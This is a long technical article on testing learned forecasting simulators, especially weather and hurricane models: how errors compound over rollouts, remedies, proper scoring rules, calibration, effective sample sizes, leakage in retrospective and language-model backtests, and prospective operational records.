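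Five observations cover an eighth of a second, less than one stride, so the model may have had no way to tell that the floor was slippery. Schäfer and colleagues suggest repeating the test with up to 64 observations, which would help settle this. The label "kinematic" also fits poorly, because the imagined walks departed from constant speed about 30 times more than the real ones did, and a model that only extrapolated would hardly depart from it. The experiment supports only the conclusion that one model, on one walking task, did not respond to friction. The method is still useful, because a buyer can change a condition that ought to matter and see whether the forecast changes.

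### Remedies and their costs

*Multi-step training* exposes the model to its own output. In the original scheduled sampling, each next input is chosen at random from either the true record or the model's own prediction, and the predictions are used more often as training goes on. Most later versions run the model for several steps and penalise the error at each one. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports that Google's FGN weather model occasionally produced wildly unphysical weather at long lead times when trained on single steps, but not when trained on eight steps.

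The computing time and memory for such training grow in proportion to the number of steps. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) tests whether using the same computing time for more single-step training would help as much. In a simple flow problem, the extra training helped a lot, but models trained on longer rollouts were still more accurate in the long run. *EO-JEPA* (2026), a model of satellite observations, reduces the computation by replacing a long chain of steps with two to four passes that each process all the steps in parallel.

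Training over more steps eventually stops helping. *Learning collision operators from plasma phase space data using differentiable simulators* (2026) reports no meaningful gain beyond ten steps. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) reports that squared error improved up to seven steps, and that training over more only blurred the maps further. Training over many steps can also make single-step predictions less accurate. In *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026), the coin-flip method improved rollouts about as much as a method that trains on full rollouts, and reduced single-step accuracy less.

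*Added noise* requires less computation. Developers disturb the training inputs at random but keep the true next state as the target, so the model learns to recover from imperfect states. *Staying on the Attractor* (2026) reviews this method. According to *TRACE* (2026), which presents a simulator of granular materials, it only partly solves the problem, because the added disturbances are small and independent of each other, while a model's own errors form patterns across space and time.

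*Training on the final state* uses those real errors without all the computation that multi-step training needs. The model runs for a few steps, and training then adjusts only the last one to match the true state at that moment. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) tried this in a physics simulation involving radiation. One error that had grown about fortyfold over eight steps now stayed flat, but the one-step error became a few times larger. Inside the full simulation, the model lasted 65 steps instead of 31, and then failed in a region that the extra training had not covered.

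Longer steps give errors fewer chances to build up. In *Timestep-Conditioned Transformers for Global Weather Forecasting*, Levang, Bartolić and colleagues (2026) describe a model from their company, Salient, that can move forward in steps of 1 to 24 hours. Its forecasts were worse than climatology by day 10 with one-hour steps, but stayed better than climatology for about three months with 24-hour steps. Slow influences such as ocean temperatures can give a small advantage in a global average, so this result does not mean the model could forecast individual days three months ahead.

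The one-hour version lasted about 240 steps, or 10 days, and the 24-hour version about 90 steps, or 90 days. Each one-hour step was therefore more accurate, but not by enough to make up for needing 24 times as many. Steps of 48 hours did worse than steps of 24, apparently because the weather changes too much in two days for the model to learn the change in one step. Long steps also give no forecast for the hours in between. Salient's own forecasts use six-hour steps for the first two weeks and 24-hour steps after that. *HRRRCast* (2025), a regional weather model, covers 38 hours in six steps of six hours and one shorter step.

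Predicting the target date directly avoids feeding the model's own predictions back into it. The weather comparisons described earlier disagreed about whether this helps, but *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that, with the same data and training, it was more accurate at long range for models that predict changes in a world described in words. When the experimenters planted a false fact in the state, a rollout kept carrying it forward, while its effect faded in a model that reasoned to the target without a rollout. The drawback is that the model has to learn each lead time as a separate task.

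*Short rollouts* avoid this growth in error when the user can keep returning to real data. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained controllers for simulated robots on many brief imagined runs, each starting from a recorded state. For a one-legged hopper, the best schedule lengthened the runs from 1 step to 15. Runs of 200 steps worked less well, and runs of 500 were too inaccurate to learn from. Taken literally, their first theoretical bound for these short runs implied that the model should not be used at all, which is another sign of how loose such bounds can be.

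Newer designs can make longer runs usable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) does this with 100 models instead of the usual handful, and with a technique that keeps their internal values within a normal range. A weather service also limits error growth by starting each new forecast from fresh observations, but this cannot help someone who needs next month's forecast today.

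*Hybrids* build in what scientists already know. *Cellular Sheaf Neural Operators for Structure-Preserving Surrogate Modeling of Constrained PDEs* (2026) does this for magnetised fluids by adding constraints from the equations to the network. A standard network had a lower one-step error, but by the end of the rollout its error was 0.90, against 0.59 for the hybrid. Hybrids can still be unstable. NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based solver with learned parts, ran stably for 40 years from only 22 of 37 starting states, according to earlier work that Lehmann and colleagues cite. Hybrids also need trusted equations, which do not exist for public opinion.

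### Whether scale removes the problem

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies for error accumulation and concludes that none eliminates it. Some people who build video models think that scale will eliminate it. An undated essay by a video researcher, *On "Error Accumulation" in Causal AR World Models*, describes a conversation with the team behind a leading model, who had barely thought about the issue. The essay argues that the best commercial models can extend a video much further than other models before the picture collapses, because their training data is so broad that even odd inputs resemble something in it. In a smaller model, drift was milder when the requested scene was common in the training data, such as a walk through a city.

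The explanation is plausible, since a larger archive covers more of the states that a rollout might reach. But the essay contains no measurements, and unfamiliar inputs are not the only cause of drift. Two 2026 papers on video, *Trajectory Forcing* and *Relax Forcing*, report that pictures still degrade over long runs in models trained on their own output. *Self Gradient Forcing* (2026) shows that when such a model runs past its training length, the viewpoint jumps, scenes break, and people gradually come to look like someone else.

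Lehmann and colleagues found that making the weather model Aurora larger helped it keep realistic seasons only up to a point. A version with 21 million parameters lost them, while one with 113 million kept them. The full model, with 1.3 billion, reproduced the seasons no better than the 113-million version.

Scale probably postpones visible collapse in video, but none of this evidence shows that it keeps a forecast close to the true trajectory, which is harder. Weather and epidemic forecasters also cannot collect more historical data at will.

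### The test to run

The basic test is to plot the simulator's error against lead time. The tester runs the simulator from many starting states it never trained on, gives it no further real data, and averages the error at each lead time. The runs should extend at least as far ahead as the decision requires, even if that is well past the length used in training. The graph should also show the errors of "no change" and climatology forecasts from the same starting states.

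A test needs many starts because a single run can mislead. In the school, a "no change" forecast of 100 infected is off by only two pupils in week eight, because the outbreak passes 100 on its way down. Many starts also help catch rare failures. If one run in a hundred blows up, a test of 20 runs has an 82% chance of missing it. The starts must also be far enough apart that the runs don't overlap. Singh's ten recordings contained almost 10,000 overlapping windows, but only 20 separate runs of 368 steps.

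The tester should report one-step error separately from rollout error, measuring it by restarting the model from the true state at every step. When the faulty school model restarts from the true counts, it misses by 9 to 13 pupils in each of the first four weeks, but its rollout error climbs from 9 to 38. Reporting both errors shows how much new error each step adds and how error grows over the run. The tester should also report the average value, the extremes and the amount of fine detail, because a single error score can miss drift and can improve when the forecast blurs.

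A simulator's error can grow over a run even when the model is not at fault. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) gives the example of a number that keeps 90% of its value at each step and then receives a random push. A model fitted to it was almost perfect, yet its mean squared error at 16 steps was five times that at one step, because the pushes are unpredictable. Training on eight-step rollouts made no difference.

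This also affects the *compounding ratio* that *SkyJEPA* (2026) uses for drones, which divides rollout error by the error of a model restarted from the truth. A ratio above 1 is meant to show that errors build up as the model is fed its own predictions, but in this example the ratio would be five even for a perfect model. It is safer to compare the model's error curve with those of rival models and with the growth between paired runs described in the previous section.

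Rival models should be compared at the lead time that matters to the user. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) found that the ranking of weather models changes with lead time, and that the changes follow how developers trained the models more than their architecture. If the simulator will be used to choose actions, the tester also needs to try those actions in reality or in a trusted physics model. Singh briefly retrained 18 copies of the robot model on new data. All 18 predicted better than the original at one and eight steps, but 13 produced controllers that failed to make the robot walk.

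## Scoring forecasts against what happened

An error curve shows when a simulator goes wrong, but a user choosing between forecasts also needs a score that ranks them fairly and a test whose answers no forecaster could have seen. The tester should settle most of the test before seeing any results, because any later choice could favour one model, even by accident. A city that wants to buy rain forecasts might follow these steps.

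1. Fix the quantity, the lead times and the baseline. The city might choose the 24-hour total at the airport rain gauge, one, three and seven days ahead, and compare each supplier with climatology and with the free forecast from the national weather service.
2. Store every forecast, with its date, before anyone knows the outcome. Decide in advance how to score a missing forecast, or a supplier can improve its average by skipping the difficult days.
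3. Choose a proper score, under which a forecaster does best on average by stating its true beliefs.
4. Check calibration separately, because a forecast can score well even if its probabilities are off.
5. Count the independent cases, which are usually far fewer than the forecasts.
6. Report how uncertain the ranking is, along with the ranking.

The choice of baseline can halve a claimed advantage. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) scored temperature forecasts over land in 2022. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2, the live version of FGN, beat ECMWF's raw physics-based ensemble by 25%. But weather services rarely issue raw output. A simple statistical correction, fitted to earlier years, improved the ECMWF ensemble by 14%, which leaves WeatherNext 2 about 13% ahead of the corrected ensemble.

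### Scores that reward honesty

The *Brier score* is for yes/no events. If a forecaster gives rain a probability p, and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(p − y)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Suppose the forecaster really believes that the chance is q but states p. The score it should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

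The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score. Many natural-looking scores lack this property. The plain distance between p and y, for example, rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying so, but only 0.30 for claiming to be certain of rain.

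The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, does the same job for a number such as a rain total. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the total is at most z, and let y now be the total observed. The CRPS takes the Brier score of the forecast "at most z millimetres" and adds it up over every possible z:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the observed total is at most z, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an ensemble's four members forecast 0, 2, 4 and 10 mm, and 3 mm falls.

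| Threshold z | Forecast probability of at most z | Did at most z fall? | Squared error | Width of range | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 mm | 0.25 | No | 0.0625 | 2 mm | 0.125 |
| 2 to 3 mm | 0.50 | No | 0.25 | 1 mm | 0.25 |
| 3 to 4 mm | 0.50 | Yes | 0.25 | 1 mm | 0.25 |
| 4 to 10 mm | 0.75 | Yes | 0.0625 | 6 mm | 0.375 |

The total is 1.0 mm. A shorter way to calculate it is to start with the members' average distance from the observation, 3 mm, and subtract half their average distance from each other. This second average is 4 mm over all 16 pairings, including each member with itself, so the result is 3 − 2 = 1.0 mm.

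Pairing a member with itself always gives a distance of zero, which makes a small ensemble look less spread out than the simulator's full range of forecasts. Leaving out those four pairings raises the average distance to 5.33 mm and lowers the CRPS to 0.33 mm. This matters when comparing ensembles of different sizes. Under the standard formula, a perfect simulator with m members scores worse than it would with unlimited members by a fraction 1/m, which is 25% for four members and 2% for fifty.

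The corrected score estimates how good the simulator would be with unlimited members, so it is suited to comparing simulators. The standard score is better for a user who will only ever receive four members. The corrected score is erratic in single cases. For example, a two-member forecast scores zero whenever the observation falls between the members, however far apart they are. The corrected score is therefore mainly useful as an average over many cases.

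When a forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error. The supplier of such a forecast needs to know in advance which score will be used, because the best number to give depends on it. For this ensemble, the best number is the mean, 4 mm, under squared error and the median, 3 mm, under absolute error. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes* that a learned model therefore has an advantage whenever it is tested with the same error measure it was trained on. Scoring only the days with extreme events causes a further problem, discussed in the section on conditions outside the training data.

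### Calibration, and what a score is made of

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this with a *reliability diagram*, the tester groups the forecasts by probability and plots how often the event happened in each group against the forecast probability. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate that the forecast probabilities are too high. Groups with few forecasts can stray from the diagonal by chance.

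Suppose a supplier only ever gives the city a 20% or 80% chance of rain.

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 20% |

The 20% forecasts are calibrated, and the 80% forecasts are overconfident. But calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. It rained on 40 of the 100 days, so a forecast of 40% every morning would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Wessel and colleagues state the usual aim, which is to make forecasts as sharp (that is, as specific) as possible while keeping them calibrated.

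An average score can be split to show both qualities. Biegert and colleagues give the general formula:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

*Uncertainty* is the score from always forecasting the overall frequency. For the city this is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. *Discrimination* measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. It is the improvement on 0.24 when each forecast is replaced with the frequency observed in its group, so that 80% becomes 60%. The replaced forecasts score 0.20, so discrimination is 0.04. *Miscalibration* is how much worse the supplier's original forecasts score than the replaced ones. The originals scored 0.22, so miscalibration is 0.02. The original score equals uncertainty minus discrimination plus miscalibration, or 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.22.

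The city can use this split to decide what to do next. It can correct the miscalibration itself by reading "80%" as "60%", which would double the forecasts' skill over a constant forecast of 40%, from 8% to 17%. It should check the correction on later days, since a correction always looks good on the data used to choose it. Low discrimination is harder to fix because doing so requires a better simulator or better observations.

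Scores from different places can't be compared directly, because the uncertainty term differs between them. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, a forecaster who always says 2% has no skill but gets a Brier score of about 0.02, far better than the city's supplier.

The ranking of two models can depend on the score used, even when the models contain the same information. Biegert and colleagues compared three learned models with ECMWF's single physics-based forecast on record-breaking weather in 2022. The models had similar discrimination, and most of the differences between them came from miscalibration, which affects some scores much more than others.

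### How many cases there really are

A year of global forecasts contains millions of comparisons between forecast and outcome, but neighbouring places share the same weather, and so do neighbouring days. Suppose that one model beats another by an average of 0.06 mm over 365 days, and that the daily difference between their scores varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. If the days were independent, the 95% interval for the true advantage would run from about 0.01 to 0.11 mm, and the better model would seem clear. If each day's difference has a correlation of 0.5 with the next day's, and the correlation fades steadily after that, the year is worth only

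365 × (1 − 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.5) ≈ 122

independent days. The interval then runs from −0.03 to 0.15 mm, and the ranking could be luck.

A common remedy is the block bootstrap, which Wessel and colleagues used. The tester draws whole runs of consecutive days at random from the record, recalculates the scores, and repeats this many times to see how often the ranking changes. Biegert and colleagues treated their cases as independent and warn that their intervals are probably too narrow as a result.

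Slow systems produce few outcomes to score forecasts against, however often someone forecasts them. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering*, tested models on 150 monthly forecasts of US economic growth, which covered only 50 quarters. They calculated that the test could reliably detect only differences in error of at least 9% to 13%. The differences they found were a few per cent, so the test could not show whether they were real. This calculation is worth doing before a test, since it may show that there are too few cases for a clear result.

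A contest can also reward luck when its questions share a cause. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a forecaster in 2023 answering many questions about US politics in 2025, with the 2024 presidential election a toss-up. The forecaster could pick a winner and answer every question as if that candidate had won. Half the time it would probably come top, ahead of forecasters who had honestly stated their uncertainty. This strategy does worse on average under a proper score, but a contest that depends on one election is too small a sample to reveal that.

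### How tests on the past flatter a simulator

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so most published scores come from retrospective forecasts, which are made after the event with data said to have been available before it. These can be useful, but information from after the event gets into them in several ways, nearly all of which make the simulator look better.

The simplest problem is overlap between the training and test data. A model tested on weather it was trained on may be reproducing what it memorized rather than forecasting. Splitting the record at random doesn't prevent this, because consecutive days have similar weather. If Tuesday is in the training set and Wednesday is in the test set, the model has been trained on something close to the answer. Testers should split by date instead. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of learned weather and climate models, requires every participant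 to train only on data from 1979 to 2014 and keeps 2015 to 2024 for testing.

Developers can still tune a model to a test period that it never trained on. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes how this happened with groundwater models. Modellers adjusted a model to fit the first part of a record, then compared its output with the second part. The match was usually poor, so they adjusted the model again, using the second part as more data for fitting.

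Choosing the best of several versions also inflates its score. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions, and luck independently moves each one's score by about 2%, the winner will look nearly 4% better than it is. A test period that nobody has used for any choice gives an unbiased score, but only the first time it is used.

#### Data revised after the event

Health agencies often revise their counts for weeks as late reports arrive. A retrospective test that uses the final counts therefore gives the model more accurate starting data than a forecaster would have had at the time.

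*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. In *Nature*, Aygün and colleagues had compared an AI system from Google with the ensemble of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which combines many teams' forecasts of US COVID-19 hospitalisations. Google's system had the final counts, while the CDC's forecasters had worked from the counts available each week. The test covered 52 states and territories in the 2024/25 season, up to three weeks ahead. They reported an average weighted interval score, a close relative of the CRPS for forecasts given as ranges, of 25.9 for Google's system and 29.1 for the ensemble, an improvement of 11%.

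Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the agencies later revised the last count available when the ensemble made its forecast. A relative score below 1 means Google's system did better.

| Later revision of the last count | Share of forecasts | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

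Where the counts hardly changed, the two scored about the same. The nine combinations of state and week with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, produced 20% of the total gap. Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually all of the improvement. The table supports this, but heavily revised weeks may also have been harder to forecast, so a better system might have gained more in those weeks even without leakage. Rerunning the system using only the counts available each week would show whether leakage explains the improvement.

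The finding doesn't show that the system was bad. Matching the CDC ensemble is hard, and a revised version of the system led the rankings for three diseases when it submitted forecasts in real time the following season. Anyone running a retrospective test should use archived data as they stood on each forecast date and decide in advance whether the first or the final published figure will count as the outcome.

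#### Language models that already know the outcome

Restoring the old data does not help if the model was trained on data that includes the outcome. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), distinguishes leakage through a model's inputs, such as revised counts, from leakage stored in its weights, which cleaning the inputs cannot remove. For example, the training data of a language model trained in 2025 may include the result of an election it is supposed to forecast as of 2024.

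Testers usually try to avoid this by asking only about events after the model's stated training cut-off. Paleka and colleagues found several problems with this approach. Developers publish cut-offs as a guide for users and don't guarantee them. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a stated cut-off of October 2023, responded that it had no information about a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents that November. When told that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date, although earlier reports might have been enough to predict it. Asking only about events after the model's release date is safer, provided that nobody adds newer facts to its instructions.

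Search tools also leak later information, even when restricted to old pages. Some pages are misdated or were updated later. Later events can also affect how results are ranked. A search for "Wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which few people outside the field had heard of before the pandemic.

The choice of questions can reveal their answers. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could be settled by 2025 only if she had already died. If the test includes only settled questions, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test, and at least 10% in another, could be answered this way. A tester can avoid the problem by using only questions whose answers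 would be known by the time of the test, whatever they turned out to be.

A common check for memorised answers is to compare a model's scores on questions settled before and after its training cut-off. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check gives false alarms. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cut-off, so none could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, probably because their knowledge was less out of date for those questions. The check would wrongly count this difference as evidence of memorisation. It can also miss real memorisation, and Zhang and Stadie prove that scores and outcomes alone can never separate the effect of memorisation from that of ageing knowledge, however many questions there are.

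Small leaks improve scores disproportionately. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give 60% to an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.16. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the score falls to 0.04, which is three quarters of the improvement that perfect recall would bring.

Separating memory from skill therefore needs outside information. One method is to compare the suspect model with a second model that cannot have seen the answers. If both models' knowledge goes stale at the same rate, any extra decline in the suspect model at its cut-off suggests memory. Another method is to check for a sudden drop in performance at the cut-off, since staleness should set in gradually. When Zhang and Stadie planted leaks in models, their methods detected them. Among commercial models, they found one clear sign of leakage, and no significant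 leakage in five others that would have looked suspicious under the popular check. Their methods could still have missed small leaks.

Arunkumar and colleagues used models trained only on text from before fixed dates. They gave each model a past quarter and asked whether US growth had been above 2%. On a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1, models whose training text could not have contained most of the answers scored as high as 0.64, apparently because their general assumptions about different eras happened to match the outcomes. So a score above 0.5 does not prove that a model memorized the answers. But six of seven modern models clearly beat a reference model with no access to the outcomes, which is much better evidence of memorization.

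All these methods need more assumptions than a prospective test. For a language model, a few months of forecasts stored before the events are better evidence than a long retrospective record that nobody can check for leaks.

### Choosing what counts as the truth

Scoring a forecast requires a record of what happened, and for weather there are at least three kinds. Stations measure conditions directly, but only at their own locations. A reanalysis such as ERA5 covers the whole globe, but partly reflects the physics-based model used to make it. An *operational analysis* is a weather service's estimate of current conditions, made in time to start its live forecasts, and it also depends on a model.

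Testing a learned model against the reanalysis it trained on favours it, because it has learned the reanalysis's mistakes along with the weather. It can also start from a better estimate of the initial weather. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023), in *WeatherBench 2*, a widely used set of tests, note that the ERA5 reanalysis's estimate for midnight UTC uses observations from up to nine hours later, while ECMWF's live forecast can use only those from up to three hours later. GraphCast's error was up to 5% lower when it started from ERA5 estimates that used the later observations. WeatherBench 2 scores ECMWF's forecasts against ECMWF's own analysis, because comparing them with ERA5 would show an error even at the start of the forecast. This is a reasonable compromise, but it means that each kind of model is scored against the dataset it most resembles.

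The choice of reference dataset matters most for rare events. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record-breaking heat over land in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The learned models forecast records better than the physics-based ensemble when scored against the operational analysis, but worse at some times of day when scored against ERA5.

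Wessel and colleagues then scored the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations, and the learned models again did better. But WeatherNext 2's advantage in forecasting records three days ahead was 10% when measured against the stations, down from 24% when measured against the operational analysis. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the stations don't sample the land evenly, but a buyer should expect an advantage closer to 10% when forecasts are checked against thermometer readings.

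Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, found a similar gap in India, where seven learned models' errors were 15% to 45% larger when measured against 458 stations than against ERA5. Some of the gap comes from comparing different quantities. A station measures one spot, while the models forecast an average over a square about 25 km wide, and the two can differ a lot in hilly country.

A forecast can be scored as wrong because of an error in the data used to check it. Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*, were studying GraphCast's mistakes when they noticed that some of its six-hour forecasts for the Ethiopian Highlands were up to 5°C colder than the ERA5 reanalysis. The error was in ERA5, which had used station readings from the wrong time of day on about 7% of mornings in 2014–16. Because the region has few stations,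 a handful of bad readings made ERA5 too warm for hundreds of kilometres around. ECMWF's operational analysis had the same error, so scoring the forecasts against that instead would not have exposed it.

The best record to score against is usually the one closest to the user's decision. A city worried about blocked drains should score rain forecasts against its own rain gauges, even if a global map is more convenient. When no record is clearly best, the tester should repeat the scoring with another, as *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) does, and treat any ranking that changes as unsettled.

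### Confirmed but never verified

Oreskes and colleagues argue that even if a simulator passes all of these tests, with a long prospective record and a reliable reference, the record cannot *verify* it, in the sense of proving it true. Proof is possible only in a closed system, where nothing outside the description can affect the result. Their example is someone who sincerely promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the person is out because of a death in the family, which the promise did not account for.

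Models of nature always have incomplete inputs and average over fine detail, and the measurements used to test them rest on assumptions of their own. A forecast may fail for any of these reasons, or because the model itself is wrong. A successful forecast doesn't prove the model right either, because different models can produce the same output and errors can cancel, as they did in week eight of the school outbreak. Good forecasts *confirm* a model in the sense that they make it more credible, and the more varied the successes, the more credible it becomes. Oreskes and colleagues thought the same was probably true of many biological, economic and AI models.

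They also cite evidence from a review of five groundwater models that experts had tuned to past data and then checked years later. None had predicted the future accurately. They write that such models generally failed because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because conditions had changed in ways nobody foresaw. Several had also relied on records too short to show the full range of natural conditions.

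The argument is a sound warning about the word "verified". But Oreskes and colleagues accept that it applies to every general claim about the natural world, so we can't use it to tell a good simulator from a bad one. The dispute is also partly about words. Rykiel (1996) noted that some ecologists called validation essential while others called it impossible.

A forecaster can reply that a simulator only has to be adequate for its purpose, and that a record of similar uses is direct evidence that it is. Parker notes that the strength of this evidence depends on how many uses there were and whether they were typical or unusually easy. A storm-surge model that has been right 20 times out of 20 could still have a failure rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 successes out of 300, the upper limit is 1%.

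The reply depends on new cases being similar to past ones, and the groundwater models failed on this point. The reply is strong for weather forecasters, who get hundreds of cases a year in nearly the same climate. Someone forecasting a new disease, or a public's reaction to an untried policy, may have no similar cases at all. Parker advises then testing the model on the nearest thing available and allowing for the differences. For example, to test a model of how radioactive material would spread without waiting for a reactor accident, scientists might use releases of other materials elsewhere. If those releases were over flat ground and the reactor is in the hills, even a perfect result only weakly supports the model.

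## Reading a live record: weather and hurricane forecasts

Weather services already use learned simulators every day. ECMWF began issuing forecasts from its own learned model, AIFS, in February 2025. In July it added an ensemble of 51 forecasts, which runs alongside the physics-based one (ECMWF, 2025). The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) started using learned models the same year. Both organisations store each forecast before anyone knows the outcome, so their records are prospective.

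### From observations to an ensemble

A learned weather model usually starts from an operational analysis rather than raw observations. To produce the analysis, a physics-based system forecasts current conditions from those a few hours earlier, then adjusts that forecast towards readings from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. If the forecast for a town is 14°C and its station reads 16°C, the analysis might give 15°C, depending on how large the errors in each usually are.

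To forecast from midnight on Monday, GraphCast takes the analyses for 6 p.m. on Sunday and midnight. One part of the network transfers the numbers to a coarser mesh of points around the globe, another passes information between those points, and a third converts the result back into a map for 6 a.m. GraphCast then uses the midnight and 6 a.m. maps to predict the one for noon. From the third step on, both inputs are the model's own output.

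GraphCast makes a single forecast. WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model, takes the same six-hour steps but produces an ensemble (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, 2026). Its developers trained four copies of the network from different random settings. At every step, a new list of 32 random numbers slightly alters the copy in use, so runs from the same analysis drift apart. The usual 50 members consist of 12 or 13 runs from each copy, and a 15-day run takes about a minute on one specialised chip, according to the paper's *Supplementary Information* (2026). ECMWF's learned ensemble also varies the starting analysis slightly between members, according to its *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*.

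The model's grid points are about 28 km apart, which is too coarse to show a hurricane's strongest winds near the eye. WeatherNext Cyclones therefore also estimates, for every grid point, the probability that a cyclone is centred there and how strong its winds would be. A separate program uses these estimates to trace the storm's path. The developers trained the model to make these estimates using records of nearly 5,000 past storms, which take up about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes of weather maps.

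The forecast arrives about six and a half hours after its start time, mostly because the analysis takes time. The NHC has to publish within three hours, so its forecasters use the previous run and shift it to match the storm's current position. If that run put the storm's current position 40 km too far west, they move the track 40 km east. The hurricane scores below are for forecasts adjusted this way.

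### Everyday weather

ECMWF has published the broadest official comparison, between its own learned and physics-based systems. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the learned system's errors are typically 5% to 15% lower for most variables in forecasts up to about two weeks ahead. For rain and snow the gain is about 10%, so its forecasts are as good as physics-based ones made half a day to a day later.

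ECMWF's scorecard shows that the learned ensemble forecasts temperature high in the atmosphere less accurately than the physics-based system does. At short lead times, the ensemble could also look worse when ECMWF scored it against the physics-based system's own analysis. This disadvantage disappeared when ECMWF used measurements from stations and weather balloons instead, so users on the ground can mostly ignore it.

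These margins will change, because the physics-based system is improving too. An upgrade in November 2024 improved its ensemble forecasts of the upper atmosphere more than any other upgrade since 2011. ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026, so most of the published record covers versions that ECMWF no longer runs. That record is still good evidence about how ECMWF builds and checks its models, but a user should look for scores from the current version.

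### Hurricane tracks

Alet and colleagues tested WeatherNext Cyclones on storms from 2023 and 2024. They fixed the model's design using data from 2022, then retrained it for each test year only on data from earlier years. Five days ahead, its predicted storm positions were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and 335 km for GenCast, an earlier learned model from Google DeepMind. The ECMWF ensemble's error reached 230 km at about 3.75 days, so WeatherNext Cyclones gave roughly 30 hours' more warning at the same accuracy.

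That test was retrospective. In 2025 a version of the model ran live. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) scored it alongside the NHC's own forecasts in the NHC's official review, *Forecast Verification Report*. The baseline is a statistical formula that uses the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms.

| Average track error in 2025 | NHC official | Google DeepMind | ECMWF physics-based | Baseline | Forecasts |
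|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 58 km | 49 km | 70 km | 164 km | 170 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 151 km | 123 km | 190 km | 544 km | 103 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 312 km | 321 km | 323 km | 794 km | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 51 km | 51 km | 65 km | 133 km | 157 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 97 km | 84 km | 131 km | 428 km | 87 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 207 km | 162 km | 252 km | 748 km | 49 |

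Google DeepMind's model did best overall, but at five days it had a large advantage in the Pacific and not in the Atlantic. Neither five-day result is strong evidence on its own. The NHC issues a forecast every six hours, so the 59 Atlantic forecasts come from a few long-lived storms and overlap heavily. If the errors of consecutive forecasts had a correlation of 0.8, the 59 would provide only about as much evidence as seven independent forecasts.

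A second season makes the five-day advantage more believable. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (2026) reports that, across both oceans up to 6 September 2026, the model's track errors were up to 30% lower than the NHC's at five days. However, the model was not quite the same as in the first season. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a newer version, which the company put into operation in October 2025, and an increase from 50 to 1,000 ensemble members for 2026.

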